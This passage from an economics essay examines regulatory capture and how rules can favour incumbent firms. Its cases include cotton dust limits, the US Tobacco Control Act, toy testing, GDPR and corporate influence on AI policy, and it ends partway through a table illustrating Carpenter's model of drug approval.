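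Suppose each of 100 plants can make 10 units at $10 each. A new limit on dust costs nothing to meet for the first 8 units, because the existing fans remove enough dust, but adds $3 to the cost of the ninth and the tenth. If customers will still buy between 800 and 1,000 units at $13, the price rises to $13, and each plant earns $3 on each of its first 8 units, or $24 in total. A newcomer could build a plant for 8 units and undercut that price, so this gain, like the one from the quota, lasts only if something keeps newcomers out.

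Maloney and McCormick tested the theory on share prices in two cases, an air pollution ruling that affected smelters and the US limits on cotton dust. Their cotton study is the one mentioned earlier that found a gain. Hughes, Magat and Ricks's *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (1986), which contradicted it, followed textile firms' share prices through the main events in the limits' history. No single event moved prices by a statistically significant amount. Taken together, the price changes suggested that investors expected harm or no effect, and the best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value. The larger firms had no advantage.

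The industry behaved as though it expected to lose from the rule. *Five rules that save workers lives*, by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours such rules, reports that the textile manufacturers' trade association called the health problem "grossly exaggerated" and sued unsuccessfully in 1981 to overturn the limits. The lawsuit is good evidence that the industry did not support the rule. The share prices are better evidence of whether it gained, and they also suggest a loss, though they don't measure it precisely.

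In 1983 the economist Donald Dewees extended the analysis to workers as well as shareholders, and to more kinds of policy. Oates and Portney (2001), in *The Political Economy of Environmental Policy*, note that he found industry could prefer free tradable permits to standards, as in the earlier quota example. Dewees also warned that if companies expect free permits in proportion to past pollution, those not yet regulated have a reason to pollute more now. An exemption for existing products gives companies a similar reason to launch products early, which a legislature can remove by choosing a cut-off date that has already passed.

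### Explanations that need no capture

Equipment usually costs less to install during construction than afterwards. Shavell (2007), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, adds that new equipment may also bring a smaller benefit at an old plant. Suppose a new type of smoke scrubber costs $1 million and prevents $1.5 million of harm. A factory under construction should install it. An existing factory with an older scrubber that already prevents $1.2 million of harm would spend $1 million, plus the cost of removing the old scrubber, to prevent another $300,000 of harm. A legislature that cared only about the public would exempt the existing factory.

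The argument about retrofitting costs applies only to lasting precautions, such as equipment. A factory that inspected its tanks once a week last year can inspect them three times a week this year as cheaply as a new factory can, so the public gains nothing by exempting it from the more frequent inspections. If retrofitting costs are the real reason for an exemption, we should expect it to cover equipment but not day-to-day conduct, and to end when the equipment wears out or the owner rebuilds the plant.

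Another common reason for exemptions is that investors relied on earlier rules. Hsu (2006) reports that defenders of a 1977 exemption for existing US facilities argued that a sudden change would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment. This would justify protecting people who invested before they could have foreseen the rule, but only until they recover their money. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that fairness cannot support an exemption without significant limits. Newcomers can also complain of unfairness, since they must compete with firms that don't bear the same cost.

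Future entrants also have no lobby. In the 1960s, California car owners defeated a proposal to make them fit pollution controls to the cars they already had. Nobody could organise the people who would buy cars ten years later, so regulators concentrated on new vehicles. The car owners opposed the proposal because they didn't want to pay for the controls, not because they wanted to keep anyone out of a market.

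This explanation, unlike the other two, predicts that an exemption may last indefinitely, because the people who benefit go on defending it. The best-known example is the exemption for old US power plants under the Clean Air Act. Shavell criticizes it for letting owners modify dirty plants significantly without losing the exemption. Two bills in 1998 would have made those plants meet the standards for new ones, according to *Billboards and Big Utilities*, but the exemption survived. Capture would also predict a permanent exemption, so one that never expires could have either cause, while one that ends when the equipment wears out is evidence against capture.

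What the incumbents asked for is more informative. Owners who only want to avoid a cost will ask for their own exemption and have no reason to care how strict the rule is for others. Owners who want a rent will also ask for strict rules for newcomers and object to proposals to relax them. Oates and Portney think it is a mistake to attribute the basic impetus for environmental law in general to polluting industries, though they accept that industries have manipulated the form of some rules. Revesz and Stavins (2004), in *Environmental Law and Public Policy*, observe that conventional standards inevitably involve extensive input from industry. Both could be right if, as Peltzman suggested, industry has less influence over whether a law passes than over its details.

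### The US Tobacco Control Act

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which became law in June 2009, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. Products that companies were selling in the United States on 15 February 2007 can stay on sale without FDA review. Anything launched or modified later is a "new tobacco product" and needs FDA permission. The sponsors introduced the bill on that day, so a company could not win a permanent exemption by rushing out products while Congress debated.

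A product launched after the cut-off can reach the market in three ways. Its maker can file a full application showing that the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", a standard that takes account of both current tobacco users and people who might start. The maker can instead show that the product is substantially equivalent to one from before the cut-off, meaning that it has the same characteristics or that its differences raise no new questions of public health. The third way is an exemption for minor changes to additives. Under a transitional arrangement in the Act, products launched between the cut-off and 22 March 2011 could stay on sale if their makers filed an equivalence report by the end of that period, unless the FDA later ruled against them.

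An ordinary new cigarette would be very unlikely to pass the full public-health test, which the old ones never have to take. Showing equivalence to an old cigarette is easier for a company with many old brands, because it has more products to compare with and knows how it made them. A newcomer may compare its product with another company's old cigarette but has to find out what that cigarette contains. The old brands are exempt only from review before sale. They are still subject to the Act's advertising limits, warning labels and fees, and the FDA can set standards for their contents.

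Philip Morris, which sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, supported the bill. It had negotiated over earlier versions with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a health group. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's leading brand. The cut-off protected the rivals' old brands just as well, but these companies needed advertising and new products to catch up, and the Act restricted both. This fits the point that a barrier is worth most to a firm that does not need to grow. Reynolds and Lorillard, but not Philip Morris, sued over the marketing limits soon after the Act passed.

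The FDA was slow to decide on applications. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported in 2013 that companies had filed almost 3,800 equivalence submissions, most of them for products already on sale under the transitional arrangement. By the end of June that year, the agency had decided six and approved two of them, both for Newport cigarettes from Lorillard, which had fought the law. The first products to pass the full test were eight kinds of snus, a moist oral tobacco, from Swedish Match in November 2015.

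In 2016 the FDA extended its authority to e-cigarettes. Hardly any had been on sale in the United States in February 2007, so nearly all of them needed full applications. By the September 2020 deadline, companies had applied for more than 6.5 million products, about 4.5 million of them from a single firm whose application the FDA refused to process. The first e-cigarette the FDA authorised, in October 2021, was a Vuse device from a Reynolds company. By July 2025 it had authorised 39 e-cigarette products from four makers. Two of the makers were Reynolds and Logic, which Japan Tobacco owns. The other two, Juul and NJOY, began as entrants, although Philip Morris's parent company bought NJOY in 2023.

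One of the four claims, that incumbents supported the law, is true of the largest tobacco company but not of the next two. It is therefore wrong to say that the tobacco industry as a whole wanted the law.

Philip Morris's years of negotiation and lobbying are fairly strong evidence that it influenced the bill as a whole, but the evidence that it influenced the cut-off date is much weaker. Health groups also wanted the FDA to review new products, and legislators would have seen the danger of outlawing the brands of more than 40 million smokers without hearing it from a cigarette company. Those smokers were in much the same position as the California car owners. But neither retrofitting costs nor reliance explains why the exemption is permanent, since a manufacturer doesn't need thirty years to recover the cost of a cigarette recipe, as it might for a machine.

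The unequal burden is the easiest claim to establish, because the statute itself imposes it. The gain to incumbents is less certain. US cigarette sales were already falling in 2009, so demand was not outgrowing the capacity of existing factories, and the rent in the $10 example would not have appeared. Philip Morris could still gain if the law kept smokers from switching to new brands or e-cigarettes, and if the few large cigarette companies avoided a price war. But the rule does not keep all unauthorised products out. Shops across the country sell unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes, many of them from China, so the rule burdens entrants that obey it the most.

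The hardest claim to judge is that the law harms the public on balance. The exempt products are the deadliest, and US health authorities attribute about 480,000 deaths a year to smoking. Keeping out new cigarettes does the public little harm, but keeping out e-cigarettes could lead to more deaths if they are much less harmful and smokers would have switched to them. But more than a quarter of US high-school students reported recent vaping in 2019, when e-cigarettes were on sale without having passed the review. The net effect depends mainly on how many smokers the barrier has kept from switching and how many teenagers it has kept from starting. Philip Morris supported the law and may have profited from it, but that doesn't help to estimate either number.

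## Uniform rules that cost later and smaller firms more

A rule can favour established firms even if it exempts nobody, as the flat inspection fee in the ferry example did. Suppose a law requires every company in a market to spend $5 million a year on audits, legal advice and record-keeping. That is 10 percent of revenue for a company with $50 million in sales and 0.1 percent for one with $5 billion.

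A start-up also has to pay for compliance before it knows whether anyone will buy its product. If compliance costs $5 million per launch and one launch in five succeeds, investors need an extra $25 million from each success.

A uniform rule can be harder on a small incumbent than on a large entrant. A large company moving into another market can easily find $5 million, while the same cost might close a small firm that has been there for thirty years. Uniform rules also do not always favour large firms. A cost that rises in proportion to output, like that of the ferries' life jackets, is the same per unit for every firm, and small firms may even have an advantage if inspectors seldom visit them.

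### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

The large company in this example is still $5 million worse off unless the rule lets it raise its price or sell more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm comes out ahead. In their model one dominant firm sets the price and many small rivals follow it. Each rival produces until one more unit would cost it more than the price, and the dominant firm sells to the customers who are left. If a rule raises the rivals' costs, they produce less at any given price, so the dominant firm can charge more without selling less. It gains if:

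rise in the price at its old output > rise in its own average cost

The firm may do better still by changing its output. The rise in the price depends on how rivals and customers respond:

price rise = rise in rivals' cost of one more unit × s / (s + d)

Here, s is the number of extra units rivals supply when the price rises by $1, and d is the number of units customers stop buying.

Suppose that s is 80 and d is 20, and that a new rule requires a $500 test on every batch. The small rivals make batches of 100, so the test costs them $5 a unit. The dominant firm makes batches of 1,000 and pays 50 cents a unit. The price rises by $5 × 80/100, or $4, so the dominant firm earns $3.50 more on each unit.

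Now suppose customers can easily switch to something else, and d is 1,520. The price rises by only 25 cents, and the dominant firm loses 25 cents a unit. The rule still costs its rivals ten times as much per unit as it costs the dominant firm, so bearing a lighter burden doesn't prove that a firm has gained.

A flat yearly cost works differently because it doesn't change the cost of making one more unit. The price stays the same until some rivals close or some entrants stay away. At $50 a unit, the company with $5 billion in revenue sells 100 million units, so it gains if having fewer competitors raises the price by more than 5 cents.

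Salop and Scheffman compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out its rivals. The predator gives up profit now for an uncertain gain later, and it loses money faster than its victims because it sells more. Raising rivals' costs can increase profit immediately, even if no rival closes. A mandatory product standard, they noted, may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. They also cited the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement that raised costs more for small, labour-intensive producers than for large, mechanised ones. A large firm could therefore profit from paying higher wages if its rivals had to pay them too.

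Customers usually lose because the price goes up. But Salop and Scheffman allowed for cases in which the strategy also increases demand. A safety rule might do that if people will pay more for a product they trust.

### Toy testing and Mattel's laboratories

In 2007 Mattel, the largest US toymaker, recalled millions of toys, some of them because of lead paint. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. The Act requires makers and importers of children's products to have them tested against certain safety rules at outside laboratories approved by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

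A laboratory's fee for testing a toy depends on the toy and the tests, and hardly at all on how many the company will sell. If the tests for a wooden truck cost $1,000, they add $5 to the cost of each truck for a workshop that makes 200, and 0.2 cents for a factory that makes 500,000.

The Act also lets a manufacturer's own laboratory count as an outside one if it is "firewalled" against pressure from the owner. *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (Ewell, 2009) sets out the conditions. The CPSC must find that the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must shield its results from undue influence, tell the CPSC immediately if anyone tries to influence or hide them, and allow confidential complaints. It needs the same international accreditation as an independent laboratory.

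In July 2009 the CPSC's staff recommended accepting seven firewalled laboratories, all owned by Mattel, in Mexico, Malaysia, China, Indonesia and California. They recommended all seven for lead paint tests and four for tests of small parts, which children can choke on. The CPSC agreed to let Mattel test its own toys, and in April 2010 it voted unanimously to accept two more of the company's laboratories (Kerr 2010, *Mattel can use own labs for safety tests*). It announced them together with laboratories from two other companies, one from the packaging company MeadWestvaco and one from a printing company in China, which brought the total to 11.

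Any manufacturer may apply, so this part of the law is also uniform. But an accredited laboratory is a large fixed cost, and a workshop that makes 200 trucks will never build one. Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs* notes that Mattel had run its own laboratories for about 25 years. It also reports that Michael Green, who directed the Center for Environmental Health in California, thought the approval gave Mattel a competitive advantage because other companies still had to pay for outside tests. Mattel had to pay its own testers, but it was already doing so before the law required any tests.

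Kerr reported that small companies struggled with the cost. Makers of handmade toys formed an association to campaign for relief, and the CPSC repeatedly postponed parts of the testing requirement. In August 2011 Congress amended the law for "small batch" manufacturers, which it defined as companies with no more than $1 million in yearly revenue from consumer products. These companies can skip outside testing under some of the rules for products they make no more than 7,500 of a year, but the products must still meet every rule. Congress also told the CPSC to look for ways to make testing cheaper, and the CPSC voted 5–0 to ask the public for ideas.

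Even with the relief, small-batch makers must pay an outside laboratory to test for lead paint and small parts, hazards for which Mattel could use its own laboratories. A company with $2 million in revenue gets no relief, although it is thousands of times smaller than Mattel.

The case is good evidence that the law burdened firms unequally, but not that Mattel was behind it. Congress passed the law because of Mattel's own failures. Mattel is more likely to have influenced the provision on company laboratories. Its approvals show that it used the provision, but only drafts and lobbying records could show whether Mattel asked for it. Whether the public lost depends on how many children the tests protected, as well as on the small makers' difficulties. The 2011 amendment suggests that Congress came to think some tests were not worth their cost for small batches. It also fits Stigler's observation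 that small firms can have more political influence than their output would suggest.

### Pollution rules, plant size and entry

Pashigian (1983), in *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, asked whether US pollution laws had favoured large plants. He compared the 20 manufacturing industries with the highest pollution-control costs, such as copper, oil refining and pulp, with the 20 that had the lowest. The high-cost group spent an average of 4.7 percent of its value added (sales minus purchases of materials) on pollution control. He focused on 1972 to 1977, just after Congress passed the main air and water laws.

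Over those five years the number of plants in the high-cost industries fell by 5.9 percent, although output in those industries grew faster than in a wider sample of 220 industries. Small plants' share of the market in the high-cost industries rose from 25 percent in 1958 to about 30 percent in 1972, then fell back to 25 percent by 1977, while small plants in the low-cost industries gained market share. After allowing for energy prices, market growth and workplace-safety rules, Pashigian estimated that small plants in the high-cost industries would have had about 32 percent of the market without the pollution rules.

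Small plants' average loss of seven percentage points was large, but they didn't lose share in every high-cost industry. They lost share in 12 of the 20 after 1972, up from 7 between 1958 and 1972. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of uniform rules, because federal standards were stricter for new plants than for old ones.

Pashigian could not tell whether the large plants became more profitable or only lost less than the small ones. He suspected the effect might have been intentional. Congress usually responds to complaints from small businesses, and he was surprised that nobody had made a serious effort to help them here. But he expected both environmental groups and the owners of large plants to oppose special treatment for small ones, so legislators could have left the rules alone without wanting to protect anyone's profits.

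The cement industry gives a more direct measure of the cost of entry. Cement is heavy and cheap, so plants sell mainly to nearby customers, and few plants compete in any one area. A new plant is expensive, and most of the money is a sunk cost, meaning the owner can't recover it if the business fails.

Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied how the 1990 Amendments to the Clean Air Act affected US cement makers. He estimated how companies decide when to enter, expand or close, given the capacity already in their market, and then inferred what costs would make those decisions profitable. He found that the Amendments had significantly raised the sunk cost of entry. He estimated the resulting combined loss to cement buyers and producers at $810 million to $3.2 billion.

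Regulators usually estimate a rule's cost by adding up what firms spend to comply. Ryan showed that in this case the usual method leaves out the harm to consumers and counts a loss for existing firms, which gained. Suppose an existing plant pays $2 million a year to comply, and the rule deters a rival that would have taken $5 million a year of the plant's profit. The usual method would record a loss of $2 million a year, but the plant is $3 million a year better off.

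Ryan's estimate depends on his model of how cement companies plan ahead, and on the assumption that the Amendments caused the higher entry costs after 1990. Still, it is some of the best evidence that a rule can make incumbents richer even though they have to comply with it. The estimate does not show that incumbents sought the rule, because they would have gained just as much if they had fought it.

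The loss of $810 million to $3.2 billion also leaves out the value of cleaner air, which was the purpose of the law. If preventing one early death is worth $8 million, roughly the figure US agencies have used, the Amendments would have to prevent about 100 to 400 deaths to make up for the loss in the cement market.

### The European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that process the personal data of people in the EU. The maximum fine is 4 percent of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. A company with €50 million in revenue can therefore be fined up to 40 percent of its revenue, compared with 4 percent for a company with €5 billion.

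*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and reduced the number of new apps each quarter by 47 percent. The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

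The estimate of how many apps the law removed is probably too high. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was removing old and low-quality apps at the time. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, about two months before the law took effect, which looks more like a deletion by Google than thousands of separate decisions by developers. Apple's store had no comparable drop.

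Janßen and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection. They argued that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the exits. They also reported that 30 percent of apps asking for sensitive data left in the quarter after the law took effect, compared with 16 percent of other apps. But the Oxford researchers say that Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so these removals could have produced the same pattern.

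The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because the number of new apps on Apple's store also fell by about half. But the evidence that the law caused the fall is not conclusive. The decline began before the law took effect, perhaps because developers expected it or perhaps for another reason. Janßen and colleagues also had no group of unaffected apps for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50 percent of those from six countries without close ties to Europe, such as India and Japan, so either the law or something else affected developers everywhere.

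Consumers probably didn't miss the apps that left, which had accounted for only about 3 percent of usage. The apps that developers never launched could matter much more. New apps' share of total usage fell by 45 percent, nearly as much as their number. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, a costly law would have made them drop only their weakest ideas, and the share would have fallen very little. Janßen and colleagues therefore inferred that the law had stopped good apps about as often as bad ones. They estimated that in the long run it would cut consumers' benefit from apps by about a third.

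That figure doesn't include any benefit from better privacy. The share of new apps that asked for at least one kind of sensitive data fell from about 50 percent before the law to about 44 percent afterwards, though part of that decline continued an earlier trend. The improvement looks small next to the estimated loss, but the two are measured in different units, and someone who values privacy highly could reasonably think the law was worth it.

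Websites responded to the law in a way that favoured large suppliers. Most sites rely on outside companies ("vendors") to sell advertising, measure visits and host videos. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 and recorded which vendors each site used. They used a connection that made their visits appear to come from France.

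| Change from before the law | After one week | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of vendors, all types | −15% | back to earlier level |
| Concentration, all types | +17% | back to earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Website owners dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, and Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms. This disadvantage is separate from fixed compliance costs. A small vendor might comply as cheaply as Google and still lose business, because a nervous website owner thinks a well-known supplier is less likely to cause legal trouble.

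Most of the increase in concentration disappeared within about seven months. One explanation is that websites panicked at first. Another is that they noticed regulators weren't enforcing the law against them, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. The increase lasted longest in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, which fits the second explanation better. If that explanation is right, stricter enforcement might have made the increase last. Vendor use had also been growing for years before the law, so some of its recovery may have been ordinary growth.

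Johnson and colleagues counted connections between websites and vendors. They didn't measure prices or profits, so their results don't show that Google and Facebook made more money because of the law. French regulators later fined Google €100 million and then €150 million, and Facebook €60 million, over their use of cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors.

### Regulation and the decline in new US businesses

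If rules often keep new firms out, we might expect industries with more rules to have fewer startups. The US startup rate, the number of new business establishments as a share of all establishments, fell from 13.7 percent in 1980 to 11.7 percent just before the 2008 recession. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) tested whether federal rules could explain the fall in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*

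They used RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and uses machine learning to estimate which industries each passage affects. With data on 75 industries from 1999 to 2013, they tested whether an industry's startup rate fell as its rules multiplied, after removing changes common to all industries. They found no significant effect, even when they allowed up to two years for rules to affect startups. Business formation had declined in both heavily and lightly regulated industries.

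The average startup rate was 10.6 percent. The study's main estimate implies that doubling an industry's rules would raise its startup rate by about half a percentage point, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of almost two. These results make it unlikely that federal rules have a very large effect on the startup rate, but a modest effect is still possible.

The startup rate also has a weakness as a measure of barriers to entry, because it counts new branches of existing companies as well as new companies. If rules kept new restaurant companies out while existing chains opened more branches, the rate might not change. Goldschlag and Tabarrok point out that the rates for new companies and new establishments move closely together across the whole economy, but the two could still differ within an industry.

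Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *The Failure of Free Entry*, reach a very different conclusion. They studied which industries attract new firms using Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets. A high Q suggests that an industry is profitable, so new firms should want to join it. Until the late 1990s, the number of firms grew faster in industries with a high Q, but the relationship then disappeared. Of the explanations they tested, including a growing advantage for large-scale production, regulation and lobbying fit the data best.

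They explain the conflict with Goldschlag and Tabarrok by separating small firms from large ones. In their data, regulation reduces the growth of small firms relative to large ones, especially in industries that spend a lot on lobbying. An average over all firms can hide this. Goldschlag and Tabarrok's own results offer some support, because more regulation was associated with slightly more job creation at companies with at least 500 employees. Their estimate for companies with fewer than ten employees was too imprecise to show whether regulation hurt small firms.

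Another paper, *Regulation Entrepreneurship and Dynamism*, from the free-market Mercatus Center, attributes conflicting results to differences in how researchers measure entrepreneurship. It finds a link between more regulation and the decline in new businesses when it allows the effect of regulation to vary by industry and over time. Because the results depend so much on the choice of measure and model, they are not very strong evidence for or against such a link.

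Gutiérrez and Philippon come closer than the other studies to claiming capture. They report that incumbents' profits rose after large regulatory changes from 2000 onward but not before, and they conclude that regulation increasingly serves incumbents. The pattern suggests capture but doesn't establish it, because a profitable industry may attract both lobbyists and new rules. They tried to address this problem for lobbying by examining how it changed after unexpected gains or losses in incumbents' cash. But firms also lobby over taxes, subsidies and government contracts, so spending totals can't show that incumbents asked for the entry rules that hurt small firms.

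This is consistent with the finding on cement. Goldschlag and Tabarrok studied the net effect of all federal rules, and their index combines rules that make entry more expensive with others, such as antitrust law, that are supposed to make it easier. Their result is fairly good evidence that federal regulation as a whole isn't to blame for the decline in new businesses, but weak evidence about how any single rule affects entrants.

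## How firms influence rules, and how capture can be told from ordinary regulation

Figures on costs and entry, like those for the cement industry, can show who gains from a rule, but showing who arranged it takes evidence of what the industry did.

### Routes of influence

Most of what companies do to influence rules is legal, and some of it makes the rules better. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) name three routes to capture that don't require corruption: regulators know less than the firms they regulate, people move between government and industry, and firms help decide which questions come up.

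Lobbying is the easiest form of influence to measure. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. In Europe, industry had 77 percent of that year's registered meetings on AI with senior members of the European Commission. These shares measure access, not success, and they combine companies that want different things.

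Trade associations hide some of the differences between firms. Two European experts told Wei and colleagues that large companies have more control over what an association says. Another expert thought that the appearance of an industry consensus influenced governments more than anything else. A start-up may therefore belong to an association that asks for rules the start-up would dislike.

Companies also supply information. Before making a rule, a US agency must usually publish a draft, invite written comments and consider them. Companies could exploit this by sending more technical material than the agency or anyone else has the staff to check, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture".

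Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and found few. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

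The study left out reports attached to comments, though, and a company would probably put bulky technical material in those reports. A company that has already met officials in private may also see no need to cite much in public.

It isn't clear how much comments affect final rules. Tran and colleagues report that early research found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, but later research with more data did. They also describe a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment involved no resulting change to the binding text.

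Companies can also gain by disclosing less information. This came up in nine of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted. One expert gave the example of OpenAI, which published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. An agency that doesn't know how developers train their models will find it hard to write a good rule about training.

The movement of staff between government and industry, known as the revolving door, gives companies people who know how officials think and whom to call. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, took a stake in the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Mistral was less than a year old, so this was a newcomer using the revolving door to escape a rule.

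An official who hopes for a job in industry might regulate it leniently. But one of the experts predicted that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, and that prospect gives an official some reason to write rules that need an expert to interpret them.

Companies can also influence rules less directly, through universities. Researchers who study large models need computing power that most universities lack, so many depend on companies for it. Companies can also fund professorships or invite academics onto advisory boards. They can choose people who already agree with them, so they don't have to change anyone's mind. The research as a whole may then lean toward the companies' views even if each study is honest.

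The experts brought up agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other route of influence. Companies tell lawmakers that regulation would give China the lead, hold workshops on which harms matter, and publish voluntary safety policies that lawmakers may use as a starting point.

Sarah Myers West, director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, sees agenda-setting in the wording of OpenAI's calls for regulation. In the institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, she says the company asks for rules on artificial general intelligence, or on models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". Such a definition can exempt existing products without an explicit grandfather clause. But a high threshold would also spare many newcomers, so the wording alone doesn't show that OpenAI wants a barrier to entry.

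### Bootleggers and Baptists

The US economist Bruce Yandle introduced the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory in 1983. His example was the bans on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptist churches campaigned for the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also liked them because their legal competitors had to close for a day each week. The two groups didn't need to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a ban, and the bootleggers could give money to politicians who did.

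Suppose a town drinks 1,000 bottles of liquor on a normal Sunday. If bootleggers sell 300 bottles after a ban, drinking falls by 70 percent, but if they sell 900, it falls by only 10 percent. The Baptists are equally sincere and the bootleggers make money in both cases, so we can't tell from either fact whether the ban works.

Looking at where the two groups disagree is more useful. Both want the police to close the liquor shops, but the Baptists also want them to raid the bootleggers. If a town bans Sunday sales but doesn't fund raids, the bootleggers probably had some influence on the details, or at least nobody was working very hard against them.

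The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI developers as the bootleggers, a comparison the investor Marc Andreessen has also used. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that some people in the industry may share their concerns. It also suggests two motives for the developers, who may expect harsher rules if they stay out of politics and are under pressure from competition. The institute says quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Both motives are believable, but they aren't evidence that the developers acted on them.

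The theory also fits too many cases to be much use as an accusation, because someone profits from almost any rule, including seat-belt laws and fire codes. The R Street Institute itself would prefer private governance of AI, with insurers and voluntary standards bodies providing much of the oversight. Insurers would profit from that arrangement, but their profit is not a reason to reject it.

### What it takes to prove capture

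Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that writers on capture often mistake a plausible story for proof. They compare this to convicting a son of murdering his father because the neighbours heard them quarrel a few days earlier.

In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission's supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the older the commission got, the more it would take the railroads' view of things. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission, but Olney was making a prediction, and the letter doesn't show what the commission went on to do.

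In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the cotton dust limits once they had paid to comply. He presumed that they now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules also survive because Congress finds it hard to change anything, or because the public likes them. Even if Viscusi was right, the industry had originally sued to stop the limits. An incumbent's support for an existing rule is therefore poor evidence that it wanted the rule when the government made it.

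Carpenter and Moss's own standard asks three things of anyone who alleges capture:

1. Give an account of what the public interest requires, specific enough that evidence could defeat it. They call such an account "defeasible".
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry acted to cause the shift, and meant to.

Stigler's best example, the old truck laws of Texas and Louisiana, comes close to meeting this standard. The laws let a truck carry twice as much if it served only one railroad station. A defeasible account of the public interest might be that weight limits should depend on safety and damage to roads, and the laws clearly departed from that in the railroads' favour. The example is therefore strong on the first two requirements, but it is incomplete on the third because the text of a law can't show that the railroads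 asked for it.

Even the first requirement is difficult to meet in AI. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but they agreed on little else. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts safety first could therefore disagree about whether the same amendment made the law better or worse. Either can still allege capture, but they should say which goal the amendment damaged and what evidence would change their mind.

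The standard also allows for degrees of capture. Suppose a rule as originally planned would prevent $100 million of harm at a cost of $40 million, for a net benefit of $60 million. An industry then gets an exemption that cuts the harm prevented to $70 million, and with the cost unchanged, the net benefit falls to $30 million. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, because the public has lost something but is still better off than with no rule. If the exemption instead cut the harm prevented to $20 million, the rule's cost would exceed its benefit by $20 million, which would be strong capture. Abolishing the rule would be better than leaving it alone only in the second case, and even then repairing it might be better still.

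In this example the industry weakened the rule, and Carpenter and Moss think capture often works this way. In what they call "corrosive" capture, firms push for laxer standards or less enforcement, without necessarily trying to keep out rivals. Critics who find capture often call for abolishing the regulation, which can make sense if the rule mainly protects incumbents from competition. But if firms have spent years weakening a safety rule, abolishing it would give them the rest of what they wanted.

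### Why a neutral regulator can favour established firms

A regulator can treat established firms better than newcomers even if no firm has political influence. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, shows this with a model of a regulator that decides when to approve new products, such as drugs.

The regulator in the model cares about its reputation for keeping people safe. It learns how dangerous a drug is by watching trials, but chance also affects the results:

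harm observed so far = true danger × time + random variation

Approval is hard to reverse, so waiting has value because the regulator might learn something that would change its mind. But patients want the drug and may be organised enough to complain about the delay. The regulator approves once the gain from approval exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

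A simplified example shows why familiar firms do well. Suppose the regulator's payoff from approving a drug is 10 minus the harm the drug does, and each drug has two equally likely levels of harm. One more trial would reveal the true level, but the delay lowers the payoff by 1. The regulator can reject the drug after the trial, for a total payoff of −1.

| Who makes the drug | Possible harm | Payoff from approving now | Expected payoff from another trial |
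|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown firm | 0 or 16 | 2 | 4 |
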